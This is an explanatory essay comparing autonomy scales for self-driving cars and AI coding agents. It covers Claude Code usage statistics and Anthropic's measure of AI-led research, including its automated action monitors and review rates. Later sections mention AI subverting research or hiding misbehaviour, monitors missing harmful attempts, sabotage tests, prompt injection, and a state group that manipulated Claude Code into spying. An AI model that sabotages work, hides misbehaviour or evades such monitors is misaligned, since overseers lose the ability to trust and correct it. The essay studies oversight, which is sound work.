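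The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the SAE levels, but it draws a similar legal line. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is controlling it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. SAE also separates Level 2 from Level 3 by whether a person must keep watch, though it avoids the word "autonomous".

A manufacturer assigns an SAE level according to its own intentions, but under the Act a vehicle counts as self-driving only if the government authorises it. The vehicle must be designed to drive itself and be capable of doing so safely and legally. The law requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

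A company also has to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the self-driving feature is on. If the car signals her to take over, she becomes responsible again after a set period. The signal has to be noticeable and give her enough time to respond, and the car has to deal safely with the situation if she doesn't.

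In the example of two cars with the same software, the second company couldn't let its customers read behind the wheel in Britain just by promising that the car would watch the road. It would have to convince the authorities that the car could. A driver who stopped watching a Level 2 car wouldn't get legal protection either, because the car would have no authorisation. The Act can't guarantee that a person will be ready when the car asks her to take over, but it sets out in advance who is responsible until then. The government plans to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

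### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis all announced plans for Level 3 cars, and all three have since pulled back. S&P Global, a market research company, described the retreat in April 2026:

- BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series. Its head of development said in March that there wasn't enough demand to make the system profitable.
- Mercedes-Benz was expected to drop its system, Drive Pilot, from the updated S-Class and EQS.
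- Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 because of high costs, difficult validation and limited interest from customers.

The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95. BMW's newer Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130. The Level 2 system works at higher speeds and is more useful, which supports SAE's point that a higher level doesn't mean a better system.

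S&P Global cites liability as the main reason the two levels have developed so differently. At Level 3, the manufacturer is liable while the system is driving. At Level 2, the driver stays responsible, so a company can sell similar features with cheaper sensors, less testing and fewer legal obstacles. This is a simplification, since J3016 doesn't assign legal responsibility and the Benavides jury held Tesla partly liable for a crash involving a Level 2 system. But a company may prefer the risk of an occasional lawsuit to accepting responsibility for every mile its system drives.

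The same incentive makes a car's level an unreliable measure of its software's quality. A manufacturer might choose Level 2 because its software often makes mistakes, or because the software is very good but the manufacturer doesn't want to be liable for the remaining errors. The driver has to watch in both cases, and Bainbridge's worry that reliable machines leave people too little to do applies most strongly to the best Level 2 systems.

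Level 3 may still recover, since S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better software to help later Level 3 cars. Until 2030, though, it expects Level 2 systems with advanced features to grow much faster. China is writing rules for both sides of the line between Level 2 and Level 3. It issued a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай събира обществено мнение за нов национален стандарт* (2026) describes a separate Chinese draft for Level 2 that emphasises keeping drivers engaged and would take effect in January 2027.

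Carmakers are also changing how Level 2 drivers take part. In BMW's new system, the driver can confirm an automated lane change with her eyes. This form of approval at least requires her to look up, but the camera can only detect where she looked, not whether she judged the gap in the traffic.

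## Coding agents and the five user roles

While a Level 2 system steers the car, the driver's only job is to watch the road. Someone using a coding agent, an AI that reads, writes and runs code, has more freedom. She may plan the work and write most of the code herself, or only read a report when the agent has finished. Feng and colleagues built a scale around these differences, with five levels named after the user's role.

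### From operator to observer

| Level and role | What the user does | What control she has | What the scale's designers leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for particular jobs | The agent acts only when she asks or approves | Which short-term plans the agent may make, and how it can tell that a choice depends on her preferences |
| 2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | She can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | How the two should divide tasks and hand them over |
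| 3, consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work | She can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over | When the agent should consult her, and what it should do if one change forces many others |
| 4, approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential | She can refuse those actions, and can list in advance which ones need her approval | How to prevent meaningless approvals, and how the agent can tell which actions are consequential |
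| 5, observer | Reads a log of what the agent does | She has an emergency off switch | What she needs to see, and how the switch should work |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release. An operator decides to search the web first and analyse data later, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and keeps the data analysis for herself. If the agent finds a paywalled article, it tells her and she decides whether to get it. At Level 4, the agent shows her its plan only for information, asks for a password at login pages and skips articles it can't open. At Level 5, it works around every obstacle alone and delivers a finished report.

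Agents at different levels can also present the same choice to the user differently. A Level 3 agent might ask what she wants from the report, while a Level 4 agent has already chosen an informal document with bullet points and asks her to confirm.

An approver has less control than any other user except an observer, although the name suggests strict control. A Level 1 agent waits for a request or an approval before every action, while a Level 4 agent requests approval only for the few actions that seem consequential. Both could have the same "approve" button. If the engineer with the forty-step plan could have asked for changes to it, she was a consultant by design, but in practice she was an approver because she used only the button.

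The scale doesn't mark where a tool becomes autonomous. The agent starts to plan at Level 2, and from Level 3 the user may no longer be able to take the work over and finish it. She keeps some say over individual actions until Level 5, where she can only stop everything. Someone who cares most about the user's authority would therefore put the threshold between Levels 4 and 5, and someone who cares about her ability to do the job would put it between Levels 2 and 3.

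Another difficulty is that the definition of a user includes other AI agents. If a coding agent waits for a second agent's approval before every action, it is at Level 1 with respect to that user, even if no person is watching either agent. Finding out how much a person decides requires tracing the requests back to a person and rating the whole chain.

### A level that the developer chooses

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer could use the same model, tools and computer to build a version for each of the five roles. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weaker one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. If they are right, a company that sells an unsupervised agent can't claim that progress in AI forced it to.

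They propose that outside bodies, such as government institutes, nonprofits or companies, issue autonomy certificates to make these decisions public. A developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised submission. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new environment.

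Other developers could use the certificates when they combine agents. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while Level 5 agents might hardly communicate, which would make the team hard to steer or debug.

A product that lets customers choose how much to approve would be harder to certify. If one setting approves everything automatically, a certificate for the agent's highest level would have to cover that setting, even for customers who never switch it on. The company could get a lower level by removing the setting or certifying a version without it. Even then, the certificate would record only an assigned level, since it couldn't show whether customers read what they approve.

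Feng and colleagues suggest setting an agent's level by the least user involvement it needs to succeed. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a helper gives simple approvals and refusals in the next round, advice in the one after, and so on until the agent passes. The helper, which can be a person or another AI system, records its own actions.

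Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent, and an agent scores 60 percent alone, 72 percent with approvals and 85 percent with advice. The agent is at Level 3, but it would be at Level 4 if the pass mark were 70 percent. If the developer installs a better model that scores 82 percent alone, the agent moves to Level 5, although nobody has changed its buttons or its rules about when to ask.

The measure therefore combines design with capability, which its inventors wanted to keep apart. An agent designed to require approval will stall in the first round when nobody answers, and it can get the same level as an agent that fails because it is bad at the job. The test is more useful for finding out how much help an agent needs than how much freedom its developer gave it.

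### What an agent can do, may do and can reach

Some later frameworks avoid this mixture by using two scales. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe one that they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. Its capability scale runs from C1 (recognising patterns) to C5 (running a whole operation). They place some AI coding tools at C3, which means the tools can complete tasks that people define. They put the most advanced coding agents at C4 because these can plan and finish open-ended work from a goal.

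Permission has its own five levels, named after how the person takes part:

- A1, "hands on", lets the agent do one bounded task each time someone calls on it.
- A2, "instructions on", lets it advise, while people carry out every action.
- A3, "eyes on", lets it act under supervision.
- A4, "mind on", lets it work without approval of each step, towards goals and within limits that people have set.
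- A5, "mind off", lets it make decisions alone under policies that the organisation has authorised.

A review starts with capability, which sets the highest permission that makes sense. Reviewers then move down from that level, as far as A1, until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company shouldn't use the system without redesigning it.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems in use at the company, both of which operate one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. These examples show that a company can hold a capable system back, but not that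 the method prevents accidents. The framework's designers still plan to study how consistently reviewers assign the levels.

A3 is also broader than "eyes on" suggests. An action qualifies if a person approves it, if people can reverse it, or if another safeguard limits the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes as reversible if the agent saves them in source control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. An agent that asks for approval before every edit and one that never asks could therefore both be at A3.

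Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, pair autonomy with an agent's reach, meaning what it can see and affect. (They call this "agency".) Their autonomy levels adapt the five user roles, with one important change: their observer can intervene, while the original observer has only the off switch. Reach also has five levels:

- At Level 1, the agent works only with material that someone gives it.
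- At Level 2, it uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
- At Level 3, it can read outside sources but not change them.
- At Level 4, it can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
- At Level 5, it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

Safin and Balta think an agent that scans new laws day and night can suit regulated work, and so can one that changes official records only on command. They consider an agent that can affect a lot and has a lot of autonomy the hardest to deploy, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes before the damage is done.

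This qualifies the claim that autonomy is a free choice. A developer can give an unreliable agent any level of autonomy, but at a high level it will probably work well only if its reach is short. The argument is plausible, though the accompanying chart is a sketch that isn't based on measurements.

Reach can also change without anyone changing the agent. In the engineer's plan, deleting an old copy of the records is a Level 4 action if another backup exists, because the copy is easy to restore. If the copy is the only backup, the same command is a Level 5 action. A label based only on the agent's tools would not reflect this difference.

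### Where one coding agent belongs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much ratings on these scales can differ. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The user can instead turn on full auto-approval, and can interrupt the agent in either setting.

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, ranks the AI's role from tool to agent. Like the five user roles, it includes a "consultant", but it gives that role to the AI rather than the person. Anthropic describes Morris and colleagues as treating autonomy as a choice separate from performance, while Feng and colleagues read the same work as tying powerful models too closely to the upper levels.

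In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE driving levels for AI agents. Their framework profiles each agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. That year, Cihon and colleagues proposed assessing autonomy by inspecting an agent's code instead of running it. Feng and colleagues accept that this is cheaper and safer than a live test, but object that code alone doesn't show how a user and an agent interact.

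The placements in this table are inferences from each scale's criteria, for a copy of Claude Code that edits files under source control.

| Scale | What it ranks | With approval of each action | With full auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 1 by its approvals, Level 3 if it does most of the planning | Level 4 if it asks only when stuck, Level 3 if it also seeks advice |
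| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role, from tool to agent | Nearer the tool end | Nearer the agent end |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, adapted from SAE | Low, since a person takes part throughout | Higher, if the person may stop watching |
| Cihon and colleagues | Autonomy as it appears in the code | The code shows that approval is available | The same code shows that the user can skip it |
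| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission | C4, A3 | C4, and still A3 while people supervise and can reverse its changes |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy and reach | Low to middling autonomy, reach Level 4 | High autonomy, reach Level 4 |
| ARC | How a company deploys the assistant | Model 2, an agent that edits files with approval | Model 3, an agent that works through many steps and may skip approvals |

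Switching on auto-approval can raise Claude Code by up to three levels on the scale in the first row but leave its permission level on the fifth unchanged. Both results are reasonable, because the user gives up the chance to refuse each edit but can still restore the old files. A manager would need the first scale to learn whether staff read code before it runs, but the fifth is more useful for learning whether the company can recover from a bad edit.

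Connecting the agent to the company's live systems can raise its reach to Level 5. Under ARC, it also moves the agent to Model 4, the riskiest model. The user's role stays the same if she still approves each action.

Companies can also disagree even when they use the same scale. Feng and colleagues rate each product as a whole, based on the versions available in June 2025. They place GitHub's Copilot agent and Replit's agent at Level 3, and the coding agents Devin and SWE-agent at Level 4. Claude Code could be at either level depending on its settings and how often it consults the user, so a single level would leave out most of what a buyer needs to know.

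### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues object to agents at the end of the scale where people have no real part, so their conclusion doesn't depend on finding a precise threshold. As Safin and Balta summarise the argument, the risk to people rises steadily with autonomy, and partly autonomous agents that preserve meaningful oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

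An incident ARC recounts partly supports their premise. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into spying on about 30 targets. The agent carried out around 80 to 90 percent of the attack by itself, which let the attackers do more than they could have done by approving every command. But people had chosen the goal, so keeping a person in charge doesn't protect against that person's own harmful aims.

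Feng and colleagues, who cite the paper, agree that Level 5 agents may do more harm than good in most cases, since small errors can build up when nobody corrects them. They still see a use for these agents in closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. This exception is persuasive as long as the environment is in fact closed. It also fits the idea that an agent that can affect little can safely have more autonomy.

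They allow another exception for work so complex that a person's involvement would make the results worse. This is a weaker reason to remove every control except the off switch, because a user who doesn't understand the work well enough to improve it may not know when to press the switch.

Feng and colleagues also point out that a Level 4 agent may be about as dangerous as a Level 5 agent if it needs only one easy approval to do the same thing. This weakens the case for a rule that bans Level 5 but not Level 4. Mitchell and colleagues' underlying worry still stands, because an approval given without thought provides little of the oversight they want to keep.

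### What Claude Code users do

How much thought a user gives an approval depends on the level in use. Anthropic studied the level in use by analysing millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its public API, which other developers use to build on its models. For Claude Code, it measured turns, each of which starts when Claude begins to work and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

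| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | About 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Length of the longest Claude Code turns | Under 25 minutes, in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |
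| API tool calls with some human involvement | 67%, on highly complex tasks | 87%, on the simplest tasks |

The third row gives the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. The median stayed near 45 seconds throughout. Most people therefore used Claude Code for short pieces of work, while a small number of turns became much longer.

The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and that trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably contributed. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have gone from hobby projects over the holidays back to narrower tasks at work.

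Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model can do the same unsupervised work in a shorter turn. Two 45-minute turns may also involve very different amounts of supervision, because one user might follow every command while another goes to lunch.

### Watching more closely, or checking less

Anthropic thinks that new users rarely need to interrupt Claude because they approve each action, while experienced users let it run and step in when they see a problem. If so, the rise in interruptions shows that many experienced users are still watching.

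The figures fit this account, but they don't show that experience makes people more attentive. Suppose users interrupt 1 percent of turns in sessions where they approve each action, and 21 percent in sessions with full auto-approval. If all sessions have the same number of turns, raising the share of auto-approved sessions from 20 to 40 percent would raise the overall interruption rate from 5 to 9 percent, even if nobody changed how carefully they watched within either kind of session. Separate interruption rates for the two settings would show how much of the rise comes from the switch to auto-approval.

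Users also rarely interrupt. Even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run, which could mean that Claude was doing well or that nobody was looking. Not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000, about 32 percent of users' reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information or correct something. Another 17 percent were that Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 7 percent were that the user already had enough help to continue alone.

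An interruption can also come too late. With auto-approval, the engineer would have to catch step 31 while it was running, so relying on interruption instead of approval is safer when people can undo the work.

The API figures suggest, less comfortably, that people check less where it matters more. The share of tool calls with no human involvement rises from 13 percent on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, to 33 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. The real shares may be higher, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic attributes the gap to the difficulty of approving hundreds of steps, and suggests that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. It couldn't check the second explanation because it had no record of API users' experience.

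But a complex task isn't necessarily dangerous. Writing a new compiler may take thousands of steps and do no harm if it fails on a test computer, while deleting a customer's record takes one step. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the API actions were irreversible, although some risky-looking commands may have been part of security tests. The figures show less involvement on complex tasks, but not whether people pay less attention to the actions that could do the most damage.

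People may also check the work where Anthropic can't see it. A programmer might ignore an agent for half an hour and then read every changed line before using the code. The API data would show little human involvement, even though her review could be more thorough than forty quick approvals. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before release. In law or medicine, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it.

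The users with 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have quit long before that. Some of the rise could therefore reflect who stayed, rather than individual users changing how they worked.

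### When the agent asks first

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent, requested missing passwords or access in 12 percent, and sought approval before acting in 11 percent.

Safin and Balta distinguish this kind of stop, which they call escalation, from a checkpoint at a fixed step. Escalation spares the user needless questions if the agent can detect when it needs help, but a checkpoint works even when the agent is confident and wrong. In the engineer's case, the agent might ask her before deleting the old copy if it is uncertain that this is safe, but it won't ask if it is confident. A checkpoint before every deletion would at least show her the command first.

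Requiring a user to approve each command still wouldn't make her read it. The programmer Simon Willison thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to behave safely when they have to click "OK" every few steps. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, which can block some actions without asking the user about each one. He also worries about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A user who approves a long series of harmless commands may not notice the one that came from an attacker.

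Anthropic advises governments not to require approval for every action, but to consider whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since constant prompts make its product less convenient. The usage data support part of it. People stop giving manual approvals as they gain experience, and a rule that forces them to continue might only produce careless clicking. But the data don't show that monitoring and intervening works. A test with planted mistakes could compare users who approve each step with users who are free to interrupt.

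Some users may not know what their role is. *Defining AI Agents* describes work by Shome and colleagues, who found that people were unsure what an agent could do and that some misunderstood when they had to take over. A Level 3 car signals when the person in it must take over, but a coding agent that has misread its instructions may carry on without alerting the user.

### Who makes the decisions

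Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives a better idea of what people contribute, though it doesn't update the auto-approval or interruption rates. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 percent of the decisions about how to do the work.

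If tool use means that a person decides what gets done, the average session was mostly tool use, even though Claude made most of the detailed choices. But every decision counts equally toward these shares, regardless of its importance. Deciding to delete the only backup could count as one execution decision, the same as choosing a programming language.

Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions. It took about 12 actions per prompt for experts in the subject, compared with about 5 for novices. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

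This pattern gives some support to the idea that skilled users can delegate more and still steer. The support is weaker than it looks because Claude judged people's expertise from the same conversations, based partly on what they asked it to verify and who corrected whom. People who supervised well were therefore more likely to count as experts. Anthropic also didn't follow the code after a session ended, so a session could count as a success if tests passed and the user was satisfied, even if she discovered a week later that the backup was gone.

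## Anthropic's use of a six-level scale for its own AI research

Anthropic also uses Claude to develop later versions of Claude. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A coding agent's mistake usually affects one customer's software, but a mistake in building a model could affect everyone who uses that model. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's concern that AI's growing role could make increasingly capable systems harder for people to understand or control.

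On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude was doing. The estimate used a scale from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

### Epoch AI's levels

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to show what AI can do in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and fixing problems that arise. Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic calls these ratings Automation Levels, or AL0 to AL5.

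| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | "adds nothing" | All the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps to look something up, brainstorm or polish a write-up | Works much as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Makes parts of the task meaningfully faster or better | "mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does "large chunks under close human direction" | "still makes calls and stitches things together" |
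| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task "end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the task "end to end" | Has "little or no" involvement |

The engineer with the forty-step plan was at AL4, since the system did most of the work from a broad request.

The name of the top level suggests a threshold between AL4 and AL5, where a person no longer has to approve the work. Someone who cares more about understanding could put it between AL3 and AL4, because a person who has to put the pieces together needs to know what they are, but may not need to if they only approve the finished result.

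### From work records to a percentage

Anthropic calls its measure the R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. The company started with internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Its models then rated R&D tasks on Epoch's scale, and Anthropic reported how much of the work had reached each level.

Epoch used the scale to estimate what current AI could do on each task, whereas Anthropic applied it to work its staff had already done. Anthropic's index is therefore closer to a level in use than an SAE level is, because an SAE level records what a carmaker intends. But the index captures use only as far as the records do. A researcher who writes "looks good" after an afternoon of checking Claude's code leaves much the same message as one who writes it without opening the file.

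According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. By subtraction, at least 64 percent was at AL3, so close collaboration was still much more common than work that Claude led.

The rise in six months is large, but the work may have changed less suddenly than the rise suggests. Suppose that in February Claude did most of the coding on many projects while researchers still made a few decisions along the way. If researchers had stopped making those decisions by August, all these projects would have moved from AL3 to AL4, and a modest change in each project would have produced a big change in the total.

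Epoch published its scale in June, so Anthropic presumably rated February's work afterwards. That helps, because nobody in February was writing messages with the index in mind. But if staff or agents documented Claude's work more thoroughly by August, some of the rise could come from better records.

### Supervising and signing

AL4 covers very different amounts of human work. Suppose Claude takes two hours to design and run an experiment in spring, and a researcher spends an hour reading the code, rerunning part of the experiment and sending it back with a correction. In autumn, Claude does another two-hour experiment, and she approves it after reading Claude's summary for a minute. Both experiments are at AL4.

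The index could therefore stop changing while people did less and less of the work. If all the work reached AL4 and none reached AL5, the published result would be the same whether supervisors spent half their week checking or only clicked to approve.

The threshold for AL5 also depends on the wording. Epoch allows "little or no" human involvement at that level. As Mint reports Anthropic's version, an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person. If a researcher asks Claude to speed up a slow program and approves the new version without reading it, her involvement is arguably little enough for Epoch's AL5. The task falls short of the stricter version because she noticed the problem and gave the approval.

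The stricter wording puts the line near level 10 of the 1978 list, the first level at which the computer decides whether there is a job to do. Under that wording, a result of zero at AL5 means Anthropic found no work that ran from problem to deployment without a person. There could still be a lot of work that someone requested but nobody examined.

There is some evidence that people were still examining the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Review would hardly slow anything down if everyone approved code without reading it. But under Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cited, the company would also gain the most by speeding up review.

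### A billion decisions in August

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Reviewing a billion decisions in a month would take about 1,700 people working full time if they spent one second on each. It would take about 35,000 people if they spent twenty seconds on each, as the engineer did on her plan.

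Anthropic relies on automated monitors instead. One of them checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out, and so gives the permission that a person would give under an approval system. It blocked about one decision in 47,000.

A second monitor reviews the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts, the records of what agents did, for further automated review. About 50 of the most urgent cases, or 1 in 2,000 of those flagged, then go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts. If the two figures cover the same activity, the monitor reviews 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see between one in a million and one in two million of them by this route.

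The monitors look for dangerous or suspicious behaviour, and the count of 50 leaves out routine review, such as a researcher reading her agent's code before using it. People may therefore check more of the work than that tiny fraction, but the count doesn't show how much more.

The figures also don't measure how well the monitors work. Blocking one decision in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the monitors miss most of their harmful attempts. And an ordinary research error, such as a badly chosen comparison, may look safe to a monitor but lead a whole project to the wrong conclusion.

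### What a share of tasks leaves out

Anthropic reports the percentage of work that reached each level, which avoids the common mistake of averaging ranks. Calculating these percentages still requires a rule for dividing the work into parts and weighting each part.

Suppose a project has 100 tasks of equal weight and Claude leads 26. If someone splits one of those 26 into five smaller tasks of the same weight as the others, Claude now leads 30 out of 104, or about 29 percent, although nobody is working differently. Epoch's rule is to split a task if AI would probably automate its parts at very different times. This makes the list more informative but requires guessing when AI will automate each part. The list may also change. Epoch's example is writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems might not need if they can share information in other ways.

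Equal weights would also hide which tasks matter most, as they did in Anthropic's count of decisions in Claude Code sessions. Epoch doesn't claim to know which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a partial answer in November when he responded to an outside assessment of the company's research. According to his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, the assessment concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, people have kept more of the important work than a count of tasks would suggest.

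Even a perfectly weighted share wouldn't show whether anyone understands the whole project. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a clean dataset, and the agent removes every training run that crashed. She checks the data and approves it. A colleague gives the dataset to another agent, which reports that the training method never crashes. He checks the calculation, finds it correct and approves the report. Both supervisors are competent, but the conclusion is false, and neither could have found the mistake by looking only at their own task.

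Conversely, a senior researcher might leave nearly every task to agents and still know how the pieces fit together, much as the head of a large laboratory does with human staff. Her project would have a higher index than the one with the false conclusion, but it would also be under better human control.

### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

The most obvious objection to the index is that Anthropic chose the records, ran the ratings and published the result. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the wider complaint that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic could also have a commercial interest in both high and low ratings, since a high share of AI-led work advertises the product and a zero at AL5 reassures people who worry about losing control.

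Using Claude to rate the work could also bias the results. Claude might give too much credit to confident reports by other copies of Claude, or misjudge how much a researcher contributed in unrecorded conversations. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the 26 percent figure, but the bias may change if agents write a growing share of the records.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and the lack of a standard method. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can check safety practices and monitor measures like these. It also plans to keep publishing the figures and wants other laboratories to do the same. These steps are a good answer to the complaint about self-reporting, provided that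 the evaluators can publish what they find. They don't fix the breadth of AL4, which would require evaluators to sample the work Claude led and find out how long supervisors spent on it, what they changed and whether they could explain it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and that fully autonomous contributions are not yet the main source of progress. This is consistent with the low end of Anthropic's claims about autonomy,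 but it doesn't independently verify the 26 percent figure.

The same investigation shows that effects on single tasks are a poor guide to the overall effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

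Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions meant that the public got little more to examine even though evaluators had greater access.

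METR's findings also suggest a threshold based on pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a post saying that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against that policy. If Cotra is right, AI can dramatically speed up research while the share of work at AL5 is still zero.

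OpenAI has its own target, an AI model that can advance research by March 2028, and said publicly that it was "making strong progress" towards it. Such a target doesn't show how closely people supervise the work in the meantime.

### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that would help more with this question. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using informed control to get the desired results. They are concerned about the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

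Automation could widen this gap because agents produce more experiments and code to check, while researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs and free up researchers' time for checking. Chan and colleagues add that a company may have the staff and tools for oversight and still skip it to save money. Of the 14 measures they propose, these six bear most directly on the person's role.

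| Measure | What a company would record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight | How often its systems catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage research | Whether the monitors can stop a deliberate attempt |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI took part in choosing research priorities, training runs and releases | Whether AI is shaping the most important choices |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Whether people are spending less time on checking |
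| Reviews of past work | The share of AI outputs that proved defective, at each degree of oversight | Whether errors are getting past reviewers |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the work needs more oversight |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take with human approval, and which without | Where the rules no longer require a person |

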